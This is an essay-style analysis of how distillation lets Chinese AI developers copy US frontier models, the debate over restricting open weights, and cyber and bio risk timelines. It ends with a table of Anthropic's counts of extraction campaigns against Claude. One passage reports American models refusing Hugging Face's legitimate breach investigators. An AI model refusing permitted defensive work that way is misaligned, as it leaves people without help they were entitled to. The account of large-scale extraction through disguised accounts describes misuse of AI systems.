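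Newer training methods add further work. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, as Interconnects calls it, a developer trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. A general model then writes its own attempts, and the algorithm moves that model's probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for its V4 model. This is distillation in the strict sense, which outsiders generally cannot do through a rival's API. That barrier may not last, because in 2025 Microsoft Research demonstrated on-policy distillation using only the text a closed model produces. The training signal comes from a second network that learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

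A follower that lost access to its rivals' models could hire people instead. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts in science, medicine or finance solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes this as distilling from humans. He thinks China has plenty of people who could do the same work, and that its developers copy models because copying is far cheaper and easier.

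Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026 and found no comparable industry there. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. He believes one would soon appear if developers needed it, since the business has low barriers to entry. He thinks losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which can draw on data from their other businesses.

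If Millidge and Xu are right, a crackdown would make Chinese developers spend more money and time, but would not stop them from achieving the same abilities. Neither Millidge nor Xu estimates how much more they would spend.

### Epoch AI's test

Computing budgets give a rough idea of what a follower has to overcome. In 2025, Epoch AI reports, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can make up for some of this by getting more out of each chip, but only if the leader does not gain as much from the same technique. As a formula,

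effective gap = (leader's computing × leader's efficiency) / (follower's computing × follower's efficiency)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power. If a technique triples only the follower's efficiency, the effective gap falls to 10/3, or about 3.3. If it triples both sides' efficiency, the gap stays at ten. Epoch AI asks whether each of these ways to catch up helps followers much more than leaders: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models.

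Epoch AI thinks invention is the only one of these that could take a follower past the leader. A shortage of computing power may push small developers towards bold ideas that use less of it, and DeepSeek did invent GRPO. But experiments themselves take a lot of computing power, and some inventions help more at larger scale. The leaders also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of computing power, came up with modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with size) and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore suspects that the leaders have the advantage in invention.

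Followers can replicate a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Leaders can also borrow from followers, so replication does not clearly pass the test.

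If replication saved followers most of their research, they should be able to spend a larger share of their computing power on final training runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Z.ai's does not. With only three companies in the comparison, it called the evidence inconclusive.

Using the leaders' models passes most clearly. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it makes a follower's computing power go several times further, though not ten times. The benefit shrinks when the follower's model is much smaller than the leader's model it learns from, and leaders could keep their best models to themselves. Epoch AI concludes that followers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot make up the whole difference, but does not rule it out.

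This supports Lambert and Millidge less than it first appears to. Efficiency gains multiply, so two gains of about 3.2 times each would close a tenfold gap, and a threefold gain from copying would be nearly as large as one of them. Copying can therefore be a very large factor even if computing power is the largest.

Lambert thinks a student model can surpass its teacher even if its ability comes from that teacher. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, in good part because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

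The computing gap can also change. Lambert and Brand attribute part of the strength of Chinese models in mid-2026 to a larger supply of chips, some smuggled, some used in other countries and some made in China. Chinese developers also have far fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average in the first part of 2026. More chips would help explain so short a lag, but so would more copying, and both seem to have happened at the same time.

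### What a rival's model can still supply

Reinforcement learning has difficulty when a model rarely answers correctly. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every *A*ᵢ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will have at least one correct answer in only 1.6 percent of its groups. If copied examples raise its success rate to one in ten, 81 percent of its groups will have at least one. V3's base model could already solve some AIME problems, so R1-Zero faced this problem only in part. Lambert himself says that copied answers are probably most useful when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics.

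Millidge replies that the lack of a first success rarely holds developers back. A model can make many attempts, train on the few that work, and repeat this until reinforcement learning starts to work. He concedes that this uses computing power inefficiently. That is a serious drawback for a company short of chips.

Developers can also use a rival's model in reinforcement learning without having it supply any answers. During the July 2026 argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that copying has become more valuable as reinforcement learning has grown. He says Chinese companies can use American models as teachers and avoid building environments from scratch.

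Lambert and Brand disagree. Lambert says that grading tens of millions of attempts with a model such as Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 would be "insanely expensive" and slow, and might work no better than a grader the company had built itself. In the campaign Anthropic described, DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, less than 3 percent of the number of attempts in R1-Zero's training.

The cost depends on how long the attempts are. Stratechery gives the price of OpenAI's Sol model as $5 per million tokens of input. At that rate, Sol could read 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each for $1.5 million. If each attempt were 100,000 tokens long, as an agent's might be when it works on a large program, the total would be $15 million. A well-funded company could afford either, but the longer attempts would be harder to hide because they come to three trillion tokens, about 30 times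 what Epoch AI estimates MiniMax may have obtained from Claude. Lambert is probably right that rivals' models do not grade whole training runs.

Lambert's objection about the cost of grading does not apply to using a rival's model to help write tasks. A company pays for a task once and can then use it thousands of times. Lambert also says that good prompts are often the hardest part of the data to get.

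Thompson also quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who distinguish a model's total ability from its advantage over competitors. Copying might account for a small share of what a Chinese model can do and still explain much of its lead over American open-weight models, whose developers are more careful about terms of service. Some of those developers now learn from Chinese models instead. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

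Copying is also partly a way to obtain computing power. When a follower sends a request to Claude, Anthropic's chips produce the answer. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and notes that getting round a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. The follower can also pay as it goes, whereas a large cluster requires a big commitment in advance. This matters most to companies that have money but cannot buy enough chips, such as several Chinese developers under American export controls. Even so, Lambert does not consider copying crucial to their post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its benefit in months.

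## The case for letting capabilities spread

Some people agree that copying spreads AI abilities quickly but oppose strict efforts to prevent it. They have two different reasons, which debates about open-weight models often merge, though a person can believe either without the other. One is that wide access is good, because it lowers prices, makes customers less dependent on a single supplier and stops a few companies from becoming too powerful. The other is that nobody can confine an ability for long, however dangerous, so governments and companies should use the time they have to build defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, takes the risk of AI-assisted terrorism seriously but still rejects permanent restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

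### From a leaked memo to an open letter

In May 2023, two months after Alpaca's release, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Google engineer Luke Sernau titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". (A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.) Sernau observed that hobbyists working with LLaMA had already run models on phones and fine-tuned them on a laptop in an evening. He expected that many quick improvements to small models would overtake slow work on giant ones. He also predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and advised Google to publish some weights of its own.

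Some of Sernau's argument has held up. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and Google has published small models called Gemma since 2024. But the strongest open-weight models now come from well-funded companies, not hobbyists. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the LLaMA model behind Alpaca. Customers have also kept paying for closed models. In July 2026, Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that demand for frontier models exceeded supply and that customers wanted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in particular. Sernau's prediction depended on free models becoming about as good as paid ones, but so far the leading paid models have stayed ahead.

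Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a fuller case in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He expected open models to overtake closed ones, just as the free operating system Linux had overtaken commercial versions of Unix. He wrote that developers want to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data private and avoid a supplier who can change the terms. He openly acknowledged Meta's own interest, writing that Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps and that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released.

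Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Reports emerged on 20 July that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Four days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

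Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories stood to gain. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Commercial interest therefore influences both sides of the dispute and cannot settle which is right.

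### Price, independence and outside research

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can lock them in. Amodei accepted most of this in Anthropic's reply three days later, though he said only that open weights strengthened competition "at least for some use cases".

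Thompson doubts that the savings are as large as they look. Open weights cost nothing to download, but running them takes chips and electricity. He says Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, but Kimi reportedly uses significantly more tokens to reach an answer. If it uses twice as many, the output for each answer costs the same. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they would if they had enough chips to meet demand.

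Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that customers can still save a good deal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures account for the number of tokens each model used, but they rely on advertised prices, so Thompson could be right that part of the difference will vanish once chips are less scarce.

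He doesn't expect cheap rivals to ruin the leaders in any case. The leaders have each new ability to themselves for months, and they use their best models to cut their own running costs. If he is right, wide access would do little to slow progress at the frontier.

Wide access also helps outside researchers. The signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine published weights, look for flaws and work on safeguards. AISI agrees that certain kinds of safety research need the weights, but Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. When someone finds a flaw, a developer can correct a closed model for every user at once but cannot change copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

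Some outside scrutiny is possible without publishing weights. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner recommended that frontier companies disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue and how far they use AI to automate their own research. Independent auditors could check sensitive material on a company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would then learn much about a company's conduct, but a university laboratory still could not run its own experiments on a model's internal workings. The research argument for publishing models is therefore strong for capable models in general but weaker for the most dangerous ones, which a few vetted researchers could study under supervision.

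### Power in a few hands

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a "nightmare scenario" in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). In it, one company attracts the most capital and the best researchers and pulls ahead until it has no competitors. Such a company could raise prices or cut off customers at will. An open-weight model a few months behind would limit that power, because customers could switch to it.

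Letting capabilities spread would do less against a company or government whose power came from having the strongest model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe that where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, the best one may take most of the rewards even if its lead is small. The same could be true in war. This is why the argument does not persuade Amodei, whose greatest fear is an authoritarian government with a stronger model than anyone else's.

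Attempts to stop the spread can also concentrate power. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a serious attempt would require restricting open-weight models and even API access, with officials deciding which models companies could release. They expect demands for such powers to grow with each generation of AI. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This precedent is a reason to worry about overreach, but it is a poor guide to biological risks because encryption mainly protects people.

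### An American right to copy

Thompson and Tan want the United States to make copying easier, at least for its own companies. Thompson objects that American developers who obey the leading AI companies' terms of service end up learning from Chinese models, and so copy the leaders indirectly. He proposes a law that would declare collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum".

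Both men also appeal to fairness. They argue that the leaders trained their models on other people's writing without permission, so they have a weak claim to forbid others from learning from the results. Tan would do nothing about Chinese distillation and would let smaller American developers copy the leaders' models openly, as paying customers rather than with stolen credentials. He wants the leaders to keep a price premium large enough to sustain their business, and he admits this is "a tightrope".

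Tan's condition about prices does not address one problem with the proposal. If an American company distils Claude and publishes the weights, developers in China can download them and get much of what they now seek through disguised accounts, with no risk of being caught. Thompson can accept this because he thinks stopping distillation is nearly impossible anyway, but people who hope to keep Chinese developers further behind cannot accept it.

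Sequoia Capital suggests a compromise in which leading AI companies sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The sellers would meter and audit the access, could keep it some way behind the frontier, and could withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. Buyers could still publish the models they made, so the abilities that weren't withheld would also reach China, but later.

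The open letter avoids this choice. The signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique and condemn "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", without saying whether breaking a company's terms of service is unlawful. This vagueness may explain how OpenAI could sign it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called the support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter. Amodei agreed with the proposal to handle abuses through targeted legal and commercial measures.

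### Why a dangerous ability becomes cheap

Toner's case against relying on restriction starts by distinguishing two kinds of policy. Governments can track who is building the most powerful AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from getting help with smallpox, they have to restrict a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

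She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Pilz and colleagues describe the economics with a simple model. A model's performance *p* depends on the money *i* spent on computing for its training:

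*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ is the performance a developer gets from those operations. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), while a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The largest investors benefit too, so they tend to reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones.

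A rough calculation shows how copying fits in. Suppose the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, and improvements available to both make each dollar go *g* times as far every year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

years. If *R* is 10 and *g* is 3, that takes about 2.1 years. If copying also makes the follower's money go three times as far, *R* effectively falls to 3.3 and the wait to 1.1 years. Copying would then halve the time available for defence, even though the leader would still be ahead when the follower arrived.

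Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer". People know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Not all of this requires AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation. It argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

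Toner still supports short delays before open releases because they lengthen the buffer, and she thinks chip controls can sensibly limit who builds the very largest clusters. She doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough, and writes that she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes from her argument the danger of AI systems escaping human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

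The weakness of this position is that nobody may do the preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour resilience, call the American government's record on it underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. But they also point out that restriction without preparation is fragile, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could make all the restricted capabilities available at once.

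### The interval in 2026

Hacking is the best-documented example. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI counted its jump in hacking ability among the largest it had seen. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June.

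That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep such abilities from attackers. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then, defenders had had about five months to prepare since Mythos 5, and seven since Mythos Preview gave the first sign that such abilities were coming.

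Lambert thinks the ability spread sooner, with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August. In early autumn, when its weights had been public for over a month, he saw little sign of unusual harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. That was before what people called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

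His test may have begun too early. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that estimate is right, the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are little evidence of what happens when everyone has a model as strong as Mythos.

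In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had earlier welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between a closed model and its open equivalent as a good balance between safety and openness. AISI's July estimate of the delay for hacking capabilities was 4 to 7 months, mostly below his range.

### Attack and defence

The open letter's main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Its leading example became a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After an autonomous AI system broke into the company's servers, the security team tried to analyse the traces with American models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the team from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 log entries. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote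 in The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong* that the case showed how open models make cyber defence easier.

It does show that safeguards can obstruct the people they are meant to protect, and that defenders benefit from a model they can run themselves. But the team needed access for defenders, not for everyone. Thompson's own first remedy is to loosen the restrictions on Claude Fable and Sol for security work. A closed developer could also vet hospitals and security teams in advance. The case for open weights is stronger for the many small organisations that no developer will vet, and for emergencies when a team cannot wait for approval.

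Attackers can use the same models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and that Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His claim is plausible where one repair protects every user, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who calls it overstated.

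Fixes help only after people install them. Anthropic studied Firefox as close to the best case for defenders, because the browser downloads its updates automatically. Even there, a median of 19 days passed between a fix and its release. Companies often take many weeks or months to fix their own systems. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw behind it, so a capable open model could be most useful to them after a fix is published and before it is installed.

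Biology looks worse for defenders. Amodei argued against the letter by citing his fear that AI could help someone make a pandemic virus far faster than anyone could defend against it. His example of a fast defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not close that gap, because vaccines still need trials, factories and people to deliver them. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post that favours open source by default, similarly argues that infrastructure may keep up with new weapons, but human bodies will remain roughly as vulnerable as they are now.

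Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs more than information. The attacker must also obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can obstruct each of these steps now, whatever happens to AI. This weakens Amodei's argument as long as the steps remain difficult, but he worries that a good enough model could talk someone through them.

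Preparation for biological threats can also begin before a frontier model shows the full ability to help create them. OpenAI had already described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as the signal to start. Pilz and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and they advise governments to prepare ways to restrict abilities that give attackers such an advantage.

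### Evidence that would decide it

Whether wide access favours defenders depends on the field, and much of it comes down to timing. Let *L* be the interval between the leader's model and an open equivalent, *F* the warning people have before the leader gets there, and *D* the time needed to put a defence in place. Society is ready in time only if

*F* + *L* ≥ *D*

If *L* is about five months, Firefox has time to distribute a fix many times over, while a hospital with old software may not have time to install even one. A vaccine that takes two years would need about nineteen months of warning in addition to *L*. These figures are illustrative, since AISI measured *L* only for hacking and warned against applying it to other abilities.

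Better evidence on hacking would compare how quickly attackers exploit flaws with how quickly ordinary organisations fix them, before and after a strong open-weight release. Counts of newly discovered flaws can't settle the question, because defenders find flaws too, and their success may partly explain Black October's disclosures. Investigators would need to know which flaws attackers used, how much damage they did, and whether they relied on an open model for help that a closed developer would have refused. They would also need to estimate how much of the benefit to defenders could have come from giving access only to vetted users.

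In biology, researchers could give novices a model and measure how much further they get with harmless laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Trusted experts could also test whether suppliers would catch a suspicious order. If the model helped the novices a lot and the suppliers' screening was weak, the results would support Amodei. If the novices still failed at the practical steps, Kapoor and Narayanan would have more reason for their confidence in those obstacles.

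The two sides also disagree about how much evidence should come before a release. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible for cyberattacks, because people can usually repair software afterwards. With a pandemic virus, the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe, and the developer could not then withdraw the weights.

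## How much ability copying transfers

The first thorough test of models like Alpaca found that they had copied much less ability than they seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

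The students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. They wrote confident, well-organised answers, and raters who didn't check the facts took them for good ones. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers helped little, but starting from a larger base model helped a lot. The students improved on one factual benchmark when they were trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling those in it, whereas training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations had made them worse at it.

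These results are a good reason to discount Alpaca's near tie with its teacher, which was also based on people comparing short answers to everyday requests. But Gudibande and colleagues copied a chatbot that showed little or no working in its answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, gave copiers better material to train on.

### Learning from reasoning traces

An ordinary answer gives a student model a conclusion to reproduce. A reasoning trace also contains the steps, including the checks and the changes of approach, so the student can learn a way of working. In January 2025 DeepSeek tested how much this helps, using R1 as the teacher. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning traces, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI compares the students with R1 on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader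 and easier set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
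| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of R1 on every test. R1 is much bigger, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the two do a similar amount of computing per token. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost most of it on the other tests. Its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

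DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, without any traces from R1. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the student that had copied R1. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's traces helped more than a long run of reinforcement learning. The result qualifies Lambert's and Millidge's argument that most of a strong model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, because a smaller model can get much of the benefit by copying a model that has had that training. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

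Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a student might need only 1,000 traces. For *s1*, they gathered about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models work through them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 of the resulting examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the team's program made it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning.

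A model trained on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as much computing to train and solved 16 problems. One trained on a thousand examples picked at random solved 11. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be due to chance, but s1 clearly improved greatly with very little data.

A thousand worked solutions cannot teach a model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned the necessary skills in its original training, and that the examples showed it how to use them in longer reasoning. If so, the s1 result is more consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' findings than it first appears, because in both cases most of the knowledge came from the base model. Between 2023 and 2025, base models became much better, and reasoning traces drew out abilities that short answers had left unused.

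*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's traces with fine-tuning it on questions and final answers only. The small model was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and the traces came from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On school-level arithmetic problems, Llama scored 0.8 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training on answers, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on traces. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11.3 percent after training on answers, compared with 12.1 percent using Gemini's traces, 14.8 using GPT's and 16.3 using Claude's.

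The arithmetic result probably overstates how much ability copying transfers. The untrained model scored under 1 percent on sums for schoolchildren, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. On MATH, answers alone brought the student to 11 percent, and the traces added at most five points. Summaries of the traces also helped, though less than the full text. This matters because Anthropic and other developers now show customers summaries.

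### Copying an agent's work

The companies behind recent extraction campaigns mostly wanted Claude's skill as an agent, meaning its ability to use tools and carry out long tasks such as repairing a large program, rather than its skill at mathematics. In experiments, straightforward imitation has worked less well for agent skills than for mathematics, at least when the student models were already competent.

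*SWE-OPD* (2026) used the larger Qwen3.6-27B to teach Qwen3.5-9B, which had already been through extensive post-training, on 5,000 software tasks. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's complete runs lowered its scores on three coding benchmarks, from 57.9 to 54.8, from 35.9 to 34.5 and from 43.0 to 40.5. Methods in which the teacher commented on the student's own attempts did better. One of them improved a 106-billion-parameter student on all three benchmarks, by up to 3.4 points.

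A likely reason is that a long task gives a student many chances to act differently from its teacher. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, the teacher's run contains no example of how to recover. Guidance on the student's own attempts covers those situations.

The teacher in that experiment was an open-weight model, which makes close guidance easy. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for teachers that return only text, as Claude does through its API. During training, the student could consult a stronger model while working on a task. The researchers then tested it without the adviser:

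| What the student learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own successes, with no adviser | 52.1 |
| Imitating the adviser's responses | 55.4 |
| Its own attempts, scored with the help of the adviser's responses | 59.8 |

Imitation added only 3.3 points over learning from the student's own successes, while the full method added 7.7. An outsider can therefore get more from a closed model than imitation provides, but has to use computing power to run the student through the tasks.

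Gains of this size are typical of the newest work on agents. In *ActionOPD* (2026), students with four and eight billion parameters improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points across four tool-use benchmarks. Of the two teachers, a Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the DeepSeek model was the better agent and produced the better students, although it came from a different developer. This differs from Lambert's experience that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The method may explain the difference. *ActionOPD* transfers the teacher's choice of action and ignores its wording, so a mismatch in style between teacher and student matters less.

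All of these students were much smaller than Kimi K3. A larger student has more capacity to learn from what it copies, but it has usually had more training of its own, so it has less to gain. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger for a frontier-scale model.

### The evidence for a several-fold saving

Epoch AI guesses that copying makes a follower's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. It bases this partly on the student models trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI estimated that to match their scores, an ordinary model would have needed several times as much pre-training on GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH.

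The two test results differ so much that neither is a good guide to general ability. DeepSeek's examples were heavy on mathematics, so a student trained on them should do especially well in that subject. The students also write out long reasoning traces before answering, which ordinary models at the time did not. This makes each use of the model more expensive, which offsets part of the saving in training.

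Epoch AI also looked for broader evidence in Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3, the open model Lambert worked on at Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is at best an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI distilled its mini models from larger ones, and they seem to have several times fewer parameters than the larger ones. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time.

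These figures measure different things. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens:

training computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens saves five-sixths of the computing. Training a model with a quarter of the parameters saves three-quarters, but only if the number of tokens stays the same, and OpenAI has not published that number for its mini models. The 56 percent figure also comes from the kind of comparison that misled people about ChatGPT's imitators in 2023. Epoch AI notes that the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and that distilled models may be tuned to well-known benchmarks.

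A several-fold saving is therefore a reasonable guess for a follower that copies a wide range of abilities into a model not much smaller than its teacher. The saving could be far larger for one narrow skill, and close to nothing for a small student model that needs a lot of knowledge.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic has published the only detailed counts of how much material Chinese companies have collected. Its first disclosure, in February 2026, covered DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Its longer September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

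| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not stated | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | not stated | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million |
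| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
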